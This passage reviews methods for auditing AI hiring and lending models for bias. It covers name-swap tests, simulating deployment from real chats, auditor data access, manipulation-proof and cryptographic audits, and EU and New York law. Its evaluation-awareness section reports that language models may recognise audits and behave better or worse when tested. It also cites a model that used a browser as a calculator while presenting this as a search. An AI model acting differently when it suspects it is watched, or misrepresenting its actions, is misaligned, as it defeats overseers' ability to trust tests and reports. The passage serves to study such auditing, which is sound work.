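The auditor could hardly have predicted which details would matter. When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial systems for brief reasoning before each answer, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with an older version. Reading the reasoning didn't help to detect the bias. In a separate test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's name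 or pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Part of the increase may come from the acceptance rate. With the short prompt, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates. Such high rates limit how many pairs can flip, just as a very low rate does for a loan model that refuses almost everyone. The realistic prompt reduced Mistral's acceptance rate from 87% to 40%, so changing the name could flip far more decisions. The bias would still be real for an employer who rejects most applicants, but the possible effect of the acceptance rate is a reason to test at a realistic one.

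### Audits that disagree

Karvonen and Marks found bias only in favour of Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite for six open models. Assertive language in a job advert lowered female candidates' scores, and coded exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores. The main cause was a label that stated the candidate's group, so the result may not apply to résumés where only the name suggests it.

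The form of the question can also change which group a model appears to favor. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models invented requests for financial help. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, requests with Black-sounding names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White-sounding names, and requests with Asian-sounding names also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked several requests together, those with Asian-sounding names came 0.067 places lower than those with White-sounding names.

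Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests were identical except for names that suggested different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also told different stories, which disguised the comparison, equal splits almost vanished and the average gap between White-sounding and other names rose from $36 to $121. Lukk offers three explanations: the models may detect the audit, they may have learned from similar bias tests in their training data, or they may be right to treat identical requests equally. The comparison also has a statistical problem, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction. Random variation therefore counts as a gap, and different stories create more of it.

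Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) controlled for this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* with placebo comparisons, in which all the names suggested the same race and gender. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, which was at least comparable to any effect of race.

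Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the data to check that they could have detected a real one. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. They also caught a mistake in one of their side tests. Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups of names had been paired with different applications, and the difference fell to 0.01 when the applications were the same. An auditor who analyses only part of a name-swap test should check that both groups still have the same applications.

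These audits conflict less than they seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated a gap of only 0.2 points in yes-or-no hiring decisions, and most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested had gaps of about 1 point or less. Both audits used short prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with those. Neither later audit repeated Karvonen and Marks's test with company descriptions.

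Names are only one sign of a person's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) shows that models can infer ethnicity from résumés without names, though it cautions that this doesn't prove any effect on hiring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that dialect alone can lead to racist decisions. An audit that changes only the names doesn't test the effects of these other signs.

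### Four tests that gave misleading results

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) cite guidance for US federal agencies to test AI under conditions as close as possible to real use. They describe four experiments in which a reasonable-looking test did not meet this standard.

Zollo and colleagues found that a model's summaries can score almost equally well across racial groups and still lead to unequal interview rates in a simulated hiring decision. GPT-4o wrote 250 résumés for a social worker's job, and the researchers made four versions of each, with a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name. Five small models summarised the résumés, and the researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording they contain. For every model, the groups' scores were within 0.02 of each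 other, and Llama-2-7B had the best average. But when another language model played a hiring manager who read only the summaries, those from Llama-2-7B led to a gap of about 5% in interview rates, compared with less than 2% for Gemma-2-2B. Differences in the summaries' tone, length and mentions of relevant qualities would have better indicated this risk. A human manager might have reacted differently to the same summaries.

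In an experiment by Zollo and colleagues, the ranking of four chatbots by toxic output depended on which language model wrote the prompts. Seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions with a slot for a group's name. The researchers filled the slot with "women" and counted each chatbot's toxic answers. Llama3-8B looked the worst over all seven sets of questions, but an auditor who had used only the questions from Mistral-7B would have ranked Llama3-8B the best.

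Earlier conversation can also change how models rank. Gemma-2-2B gave toxic answers more often than the larger Gemma-2-9B when asked a single hostile question about gay people. But it consistently did better than the larger model when up to five ordinary exchanges about maths or health came before the question.

In the last experiment, Zollo and colleagues varied the "guidance scale", a setting that users can change. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women, and used a classifier to score the sexual content. At a guidance scale of 3, images of the four groups had similar scores. At 7 and above, images of Latina women scored far higher than the others.

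All these models are now old, and most are small, so the rankings no longer matter. But in the last three experiments, an auditor who used only one template and one setting would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

### Evaluation awareness

A language model may also answer differently because the prompt looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." It can change the model's answers during an audit even if the bank does nothing to alter them.

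Models can easily recognise an obvious name swap. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier prompts and asked what the prompts were for. Answering in their own words, the models described the obvious comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time and the disguised ones 2% of the time. When "fairness test" was one of several answers to choose from, the figure for disguised comparisons rose to 70%. However, the models also chose that answer for 74% of the placebo comparisons, so the multiple-choice question was itself suggesting the answer.

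Gao and Kreiss (2025) show in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* that test-like wording can change answers whether or not a model recognises a test. They asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with features such as a moustache or long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Gao and Kreiss call this change in behaviour a "testing mode", but they don't mean a separate state inside the model.

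OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares tests with real use and measures evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real ChatGPT conversations | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
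| The model reasons about how others will oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first measure shows only that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, not that it noticed during the test or acted differently as a result. The other two count only what the model writes in its reasoning. A rubric in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has the same limit. It gives the top score only if the model explicitly states that it is in a test, so a model that recognises a test without mentioning it would score low.

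Even with a reliable measurement of the model's suspicion, the auditor wouldn't know which way to correct the result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse than usual if it thinks the systems it is attacking are simulated, and better if it suspects a test of its alignment. Some suspicion may also be harmless. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a test remains representative if the task itself makes the model suspicious, because the same task will do so in real use.

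Models don't always show high awareness of being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model mentioned being tested about as often in tests as on real prompts, except in tests of attempts to bypass safeguards. This is the developer's own measurement, and it too relies on what the model states.

### Tests built on real conversations

An auditor who wants more natural prompts could ask a language model to play the user, but the imitations differ from real messages. *MirrorBench* (2026) notes that simulated users tend to be wordy and too cooperative. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 reconstructed the hidden last user message in each of 998 real conversations. The real messages averaged 4.07 on a five-point scale of resemblance to a user's writing, and the reconstructions averaged 2.94.

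Human ratings don't establish whether invented conversations are realistic. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), people rated invented conversations on science about as realistic as real ones, but rated those on moral questions less realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests mental-health chatbots, warns that it's unclear what raters should compare invented conversations with.

Williams and colleagues avoid invented prompts by taking a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can compare its forecast with what happened. The method gives something close to a population rate because its prompts are sampled from real use.

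The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts. Those prompts were real ones that had caused trouble before, so this doesn't show how well invented prompts would have done. The comparison for evaluation awareness did include handwritten tests, and the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

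Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst error was for replies in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the test software and the live system. Like any random sample, the simulated conversations can also miss rare failures. Only OpenAI can check these results, because the conversations are private and its own models did the grading.

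An outside auditor can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers created in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most outside auditors would have to work without the model's private reasoning. For the kinds of misbehaviour that the grader normally detects from that reasoning, hiding it raised the error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1.

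These figures are for general chat. An auditor of the bank's hiring model would need real applications and the bank's own instructions.

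## What an auditor gains from more data or stronger guarantees

The bank might release some information about its real applicants even if it won't hand over every record. How much this helps the loan auditor depends on the form the information takes.

| What the bank adds | What the auditor can now calculate | What the auditor still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginals, such as the share of applicants at each income | Narrower bounds on the group gap, and some averages | How the variables combine |
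| Approval counts for women and men | The group gap | The reason for the gap, and any other grouping |
| A small random sample of applications | Any population average, with a wide margin | Rare behaviour and small groups |
| A synthetic dataset fitted to real applications | The same averages, with errors of unknown size | Proof that the synthetic records preserve the gap |
| All the applications | The same averages, with no sampling error | Whether the decisions were right |
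| All the applications with their outcomes | Repayment rates among approved applicants | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |

### Totals and counts

Marginals for each sex narrow the bounds on the group gap, as in the earlier two-group example. Marginal information can also correct some results completely. In the savings example, the applicants' average savings alone determined the slope of the partial dependence curve, so if the bank discloses that average, the auditor can replace the misleading slope of +0.2 with the correct −0.2. An accumulated local effects curve would instead require the average savings of people who request each amount.

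An auditor can calculate the gap in approval rates between two groups from four counts, without querying the model. If the bank approved 2,000 of 4,000 women and 3,600 of 6,000 men, the approval rates are 50% and 60%. The counts don't show why the gap exists, but queries might help explain it. If the auditor has an exact copy of the model and knows that its output doesn't depend on sex, the 10-point gap must come from other variables.

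An auditor measuring a gap between groups gains more from the right four counts than from unlimited queries to the model. *Access Denied* describes a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare benefits. The institute couldn't query the model and had no individual records. It had only confusion matrices, which count how many of a model's predictions were right and wrong for each group, but its comparison served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

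### A sample of real applications

A random sample is more flexible than counts, because the auditor can group the applicants in any way the records allow. With query access, the sample doesn't have to include the bank's decisions, because the auditor can send each application to the model.

With 500 women and 500 men, the 95% margin of error for the difference in approval rates is about 6 percentage points. It falls to about 2 points with 5,000 of each. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants are women, the margin is about 10 points, so the auditor should ask for equal numbers of each sex where possible.

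The auditor can also switch the sex on each real application and query the model again. The share of answers that change then estimates the rate across all the applications the bank received, which the 738 invented pairs couldn't do. With 1,000 applications drawn at random, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points. But a sample of that size can miss rare failures. If none of the 1,000 applications triggers one, the auditor can conclude only that fewer than 0.3% of real applications do.

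### What happens when the data are incomplete

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits in which the auditor receives less than the full data. They used two US datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, with a model predicting whether they will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, with a model predicting whether they have public health insurance. The simulated organisation trained each model on 70% of the records, and the auditor used some version of the other 30% to measure a racial gap.

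The researchers considered three kinds of access: confusion matrices alone, individual records with the model's predictions, and individual records without the model. They degraded the data in five ways, by cutting the sample, removing variables, deleting values, adding noise to counts, and replacing the records with synthetic ones. Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so they also created a large-gap version of each dataset by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

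To judge each audit, they used the complete audit data to calculate a 95% interval for the gap, then counted how many of the degraded audit's estimates fell inside it. The table shows the results for an auditor who has individual records and the model's predictions.

| What the auditor received | Reoffending, small gap | Reoffending, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
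| A random 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| A random 3% of the records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| All records, without the weakest variable | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| All records, without the six weakest variables | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
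| Synthetic records from CTGAN | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records from PrivBayes | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

An estimate can fall outside the interval and still be reasonable. The full insurance audit used about 66,500 records, so its interval was narrow, and an auditor with 2,000 of those records could easily miss it by a point or two. Errors that change the conclusion are more serious. When the true gap was 7 points, over 10% of audits with 1,000 records and 25% of those with 500 pointed to the wrong group. Random sampling alone would cause this error less than 2% of the time with 1,000 records and about 6% of the time with 500, so the figures probably also include variation from retraining the model and resampling the records.

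Missing variables affect an auditor who queries the model more than one who receives the model's decisions. If the bank removes savings from the data but includes its decision on each application, the group gap stays the same. An auditor who has to query the model with savings blank may get different answers and therefore a different gap. In the large-gap versions, removing variables pushed the estimates towards zero. The bank can therefore protect privacy by sharing fewer variables along with its decisions, but the auditor then has to trust that those decisions are genuine.

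When people in the disadvantaged group had more missing values, the audits exaggerated the gap if the true gap was near zero and slightly understated it if the true gap was large. In their plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) say that incomplete data are more likely to hide disparities than to exaggerate them, so an audit that finds a worrying disparity deserves attention even if its data are imperfect. That advice is reasonable for a large gap, but an auditor who finds a small one should first check whether values are missing more often in one group.

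An auditor with records but no access to the model can train a replica if they know the model's type and settings. In the reoffending case, this took about 160% more records than the ordinary audit to get at least 90% of estimates inside the interval. The loan auditor can query the real model, so they don't need the extra records.

### Synthetic records and noisy counts

An organisation that can't release real records may offer synthetic ones, made by a generator that has learned patterns from the originals. Although these draw on real people's data, unlike the artificial applications in the earlier sections, they were the least reliable substitute in the experiments. The researchers trained four generators on 7,500 records from the parole data and 20,000 from the insurance data. Whenever the real data showed a gap, the synthetic data understated it. Data from PrivBayes, a generator designed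 to protect privacy, showed no gap even in the large-gap versions.

A likely reason is that the generators weaken the relationship between race and the other variables, which independently drawn applications lack altogether.

The evidence against synthetic data isn't conclusive. The large gaps were artificial, and a generator might reproduce real ones better. Ramineni and colleagues reported much smaller errors with a different method, though these were the best results from several ways of splitting the data. *P2NIA* proposes that the platform send the auditor privacy-protected data instead of maintaining an API, and reports that synthetic data can improve fairness estimates. But it considers auditors who don't know the platform's data distribution, whereas *Access Denied* compares synthetic data with the real records. Synthetic data could therefore be better than uniform random applications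 and still be a poor replacement for real ones.

Adding noise to counts worked better. Differential privacy limits how much any published result can reveal about one person, usually by adding random noise. The parameter ε controls the amount of noise, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. In these experiments, the typical error in each count was 1/ε people, or 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 people at ε = 0.05. An error of 20 people changes the approval rate by 4 percentage points in a group of 500 women, but by 0.4 points in a group of 5,000.

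With the full audit data, every estimate fell inside the interval at ε = 0.5, and between 63% and 99% did at ε = 0.05. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.5, only 41% of estimates for the large-gap version of reoffending and 8% for that of insurance fell inside it. The researchers thought the remaining errors were unlikely to mislead an auditor about whether a gap existed. They recommend that organisations publish at least noisy counts, but not as a replacement for individual records. They also suggest secure systems in which auditors can analyse real records without taking copies.

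### Complete records and outcomes

If the loan auditor has every application from the past year, they can calculate the group gap for that year with no sampling error. They can also use real applications instead of invented ones in methods that depend on how variables are related, such as restricted permutations and conditional Shapley values. The results may not apply to next year's applicants, particularly if the bank starts advertising to new customers.

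Outcomes let the auditor compare the model's decisions with what happened. *Access Denied* assumes the auditor has everyone's true outcome. But the bank has no outcomes for the applicants it refused, so even its complete records don't provide the true positive rate.

The bank could estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by approving a small random share of them. Suppose the model approves 50 of every 100 women, and 40 of those 50 repay. If 40% of the randomly approved women repay, the auditor can estimate that 20 of the 50 refused women would have repaid. The estimated true positive rate is then 40/60, or 67%. However, the bank would be lending to people the model predicts will default, and some of them will be harmed by debts they can't repay.

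### Whether the answers are genuine

More data wouldn't show whether the model behind the auditor's login is the one that decides on customers' applications. Operators can respond differently to queries they recognise as a test. Some language models may also detect tests themselves (evaluation awareness) and respond differently.

The simplest defence is to ask real customers for their applications and the decisions they received, then send the same applications through the audit login. If the model has no random element and hasn't changed in between, any difference in the decisions is evidence that the audit isn't testing what customers face. The auditor doesn't need to know P, because even one difference matters, but a few matches don't prove that the other answers are genuine.

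### Preventing later changes

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a company that answers truthfully during the audit and changes its model afterwards. The new model only has to belong to a family the company has declared and give the same answers to the auditor's queries. An audit is "manipulation-proof" if its estimate of the group gap stays accurate for every such model.

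Suppose the bank declares that its model approves everyone above some income threshold, which may differ for women and men. The auditor can find each threshold in eight queries by repeatedly halving the range of incomes where it could lie. After 16 queries, every model in the declared family that agrees with the answers makes the same decisions on all applications, so the bank can't move either threshold without contradicting a recorded answer. With 16 random queries, a wide gap would usually remain between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one, and the bank could move the threshold within that gap.

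For more complicated families, Yan and Zhang describe a strategy that chooses each query to minimise the number still needed in the worst case. No deterministic strategy has a better worst case, but computing which query to choose is intractable. They also give a more practical randomised version that needs only moderately more queries.

Both versions require P. To focus on the number of queries, Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows the distribution or can draw as many unlabelled cases from it as needed. In the example, 16 queries determine the two thresholds, but the auditor still needs to know how many women and men earn more than each threshold. The auditor could use the same strategy with a chosen Q, but the guarantee would then cover only the gap under Q.

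### Models that can fit any answers

The defence becomes much weaker if the declared family contains very flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a family that can produce any pattern of decisions. They prove that the range of possible gaps after the audit is

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

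where a range of 2 means that the gap could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. If the auditor has queried 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8. Nothing in the formula depends on which members of a group the auditor picks, so no strategy can beat random sampling. An auditor who doesn't know the model family is in the same position, because they can't rule out any pattern.

They tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, with 500 combinations of settings and audits that covered 10% of each dataset. On the Adult data, the bank could change the gap only slightly with simple models, but the range for the most flexible models was almost 2. On a dataset of only 395 students, even simple models could be flexible enough to allow large changes in the gap. The effect was much smaller on the COMPAS data, where none of the models could fit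 arbitrary answers well.

These ranges describe the worst case, which a bank is unlikely to produce. To reach the limit, the new model would have to approve every woman and refuse every man among the applicants the auditor hadn't queried, or the reverse, which would make it useless for lending. The proof shows that answers from random sampling can't guarantee much about a future model, not that they give a poor estimate of the current gap. An auditor who can return without warning and draw new applications has less need for such a guarantee.

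Ajarra and Basu instead use queries that each contain one person from every protected group, and the auditor doesn't see the model's answer for any individual. This limits what the auditor can learn about the model beyond its fairness, so the company has less reason to fear that someone will copy the model. The auditor can pair people from different groups arbitrarily, without modeling how the groups are related, but still draws them from a pool of real cases.

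### Checking answers against prior knowledge

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) addresses dishonest answers during the audit itself. It assumes the worst case, in which the company receives all the queries at once and knows they come from an auditor. The auditor has a private set of cases with correct answers and checks the model's answers against them. Too many disagreements suggest the company has altered some of its answers.

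Suppose the loan auditor has 1,000 real applications, each with an expert's judgement of the right decision. The best models the auditor can train disagree with the expert on 15% of them, so the auditor uses 15% as the limit. If the bank's answers show no gap between women and men but disagree with the expert on 22% of the applications, the auditor has reason to suspect that the bank altered its answers to remove a gap. But the bank may have a bad model. The theory rules out false accusations by assuming that an honest bank's model always stays within the limit.

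The correct answers must remain private, because a company that knows them can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The method also depends on how unequal the correct answers are. If the expert would approve the same share of women and men, the most accurate answers already have no gap, and according to the proof the auditor has no chance of detecting the change. Detection becomes more likely as the smallest change that would equalize the expert's approval rates approaches the limit on disagreements.

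The experiments used US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, with audit samples of 100 to 5,000 cases. A company could sometimes hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. For a model that recognises smiles, the gap a company could hide fell towards zero as the sample grew, because smiles are easy to recognise and honest models make few mistakes. In the other three experiments, some of the gap remained hidden at every sample size. Predicting who will repay a loan is also difficult, so extra cases might not be enough there either.

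This method needs cases drawn from P to measure the group gap. The honesty check alone could use invented applications that an expert has judged, as long as the bank can't predict those judgements.

### Hiding the test cases

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the company from knowing which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of cases, and the company records the model's answer to each one. The auditor then reads a random selection of those answers using a cryptographic method called private information retrieval, which hides the selection from the company and the remaining answers from the auditor.

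The auditor also needs a few control cases for which they already know the genuine answer, for example from real customers. If the company has altered m of n answers, the probability that k control cases reveal it is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the company doesn't recognise a control case.

Suppose the true approval gap is 12 points and the bank passes the audit if the measured gap is 5 points or less. In an ordinary audit of 500 women and 500 men, the bank would need to alter 35 answers (3.5%) to pass. With five control cases and q = 0.8, the auditor has a 13% chance of noticing. If the auditor instead selects the 1,000 cases secretly from an agreed set of 10,000, a bank that reduces the gap in the whole set to exactly 5 points will fail about half the time, because a random selection may show a slightly larger gap. To have about a 90% chance of passing, the bank would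 have to remove the gap entirely by altering 600 answers (6%), which raises the auditor's chance of noticing to 22%.

That is similar to the published results, in which hiding the test cases often roughly doubled the probability of detection. The gain comes from the extra safety margin, not from the size of the larger set, because each control case has the same chance of revealing altered answers when the same percentage are altered. The published figures may be somewhat too high, because they assume a number of alterations that is enough to pass the audit, and a company might pass with fewer. When the smaller group made up only about 8% of the cases and the gap was under 1 point, the probability of detection remained very small even with 50 control cases.

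Godinot and colleagues say the agreed cases should represent the real distribution. If the auditor invents them from the schema, the method can still protect the answers, but the audit will measure the wrong population.

They also review stronger cryptographic methods. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. These methods require more cooperation and can require much more computing. Secure hardware requires the auditor to trust its manufacturer.

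| Defence | What it assumes | Whether it needs P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing answers with real customers' decisions | Some customers share genuine decisions | No, to find a contradiction |
| Manipulation-proof queries | The bank answers truthfully during the audit and keeps to the declared model family | Yes, for the group gap |
| Prior knowledge | The auditor has private, correct answers, and honest models rarely disagree with them | Yes, for the group gap; no, for the honesty check |
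| Hidden test cases | Both sides agree on a set of cases, and the auditor has some control cases | Yes, for the group gap; no, to hide the selection |

### Assumptions that need checking

Every defence in the table relies on something the auditor may be unable to confirm from the model's answers. Le Merrer and Tredan warn that each added assumption can make an audit more efficient but also gives the company another way to manipulate it. If the bank declares that it uses a simple threshold model but uses a flexible one, the 16 queries provide no guarantee.

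The same applies to data from the bank. Le Merrer and Tredan cite a proof that a company can choose a sample that passes a fairness test and still looks representative, even to an auditor who knows the true distribution. The auditor should therefore select the sample independently. Le Merrer and Tredan also argue that outside powers, such as a legal right to inspect the data on a company's servers, must back up any information the company discloses. When several assumptions would work, they prefer those that reveal least about the model's internals, because these are more likely to remain valid when the company changes its technology.

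### The dispute over minimum access

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than query access. They want auditors to see a model's internals and have "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, development methods and the company's own evaluations. With this information, an auditor could check some of the company's claims as well as search for rare failures.

Le Merrer and Tredan accept that many query-based attacks are inefficient versions of attacks that use a model's internals. They reply that outside auditors usually can't get more than query access, and that methods based on internals have to be adapted to each model. A matched-pair test works on a decision tree or a neural network without modification.

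Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that regulators should guarantee auditors at least query access. They consider it a good balance between auditors' needs and companies' concerns about privacy and trade secrets, and propose giving auditors more access when the question requires it. Cathy O'Neil, who founded an algorithm-auditing company, also defended black-box audits in 2024, but the audits she defended use historical records, not synthetic inputs.

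These positions are more compatible than they sound. Cen and Alur's minimum is enough to prove that changing an applicant's sex can change a decision, but measuring how many people a model affects requires O'Neil's historical records. Neither is enough to rule out a hidden rule in a large neural network, and on that question Casper and colleagues have the stronger case. None of these arguments supports a single minimum for every audit. The Dutch investigation had no query access, and even a complete view of the loan model's internals would not reveal the bank's approval gap.

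### What the law grants

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias no more than a year before use. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people, or how often it gives them a high score, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. This calculation doesn't use true outcomes, although Koshiyama and colleagues interpret the law as requiring them.

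The city's rules normally require historical data, meaning data from employers' real use of the tool. An employer can rely on other employers' data only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. The auditor may use test data if there aren't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. The rules define test data as data that aren't historical, so test data can include invented candidates. The published summary must explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and how they obtained or generated the test data. For an audit based on artificial inputs, that explanation should include Q, because the selection rates depend on it.

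The European Union's AI Act gives rights of access mainly to public authorities. Under Article 74, national market surveillance authorities can obtain the documentation and the training, validation and test data that a provider used to develop a high-risk system, including through an API. They can also request the source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods weren't enough. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. For a bank in the EU, the authority would usually be its financial supervisor. Article 74 lists only development data, which don't necessarily supply P.

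Article 92 covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind a hiring tool. It lets the European Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the provider's information is insufficient. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

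The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which both articles apply. But an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, Article 74 will therefore probably be of little help to an authority that wants to examine a loan model.

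Neither article gives an independent auditor a right to the bank's data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. A private auditor would have to negotiate access with the bank or work for an authority that can demand it.
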